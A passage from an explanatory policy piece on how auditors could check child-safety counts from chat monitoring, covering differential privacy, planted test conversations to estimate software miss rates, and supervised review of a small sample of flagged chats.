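A company can also use differential privacy, which adds a small random number to each count so that nobody can work out whether a particular child was included. At a fairly strict setting, the random number would typically be about 10 to 15, which makes no practical difference to a count of 20,000 children but makes a count of five useless. The method therefore works best for the largest operators, where the case for examining patterns is also strongest.

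One way for the auditor to check the counts without anyone reading children's chats is to plant test conversations among the real ones. If the auditor plants 1,000 conversations that contain a dangerous reply, without telling the company which they are, and the company's software finds 700 of them, the software probably misses about 30 percent of similar cases among real children.

Auditors would probably have to read some chats, because software can mistake a joke for a threat. They could read a small random sample of flagged chats on the company's premises, with names removed and no copying allowed. Adam's Law already lets companies impose limits like these on auditors. Reading the sample would still intrude on a few children, but the company can already read the same chats. Keeping auditors out would hide the chats only from the people whose job is to check how the company treats children.
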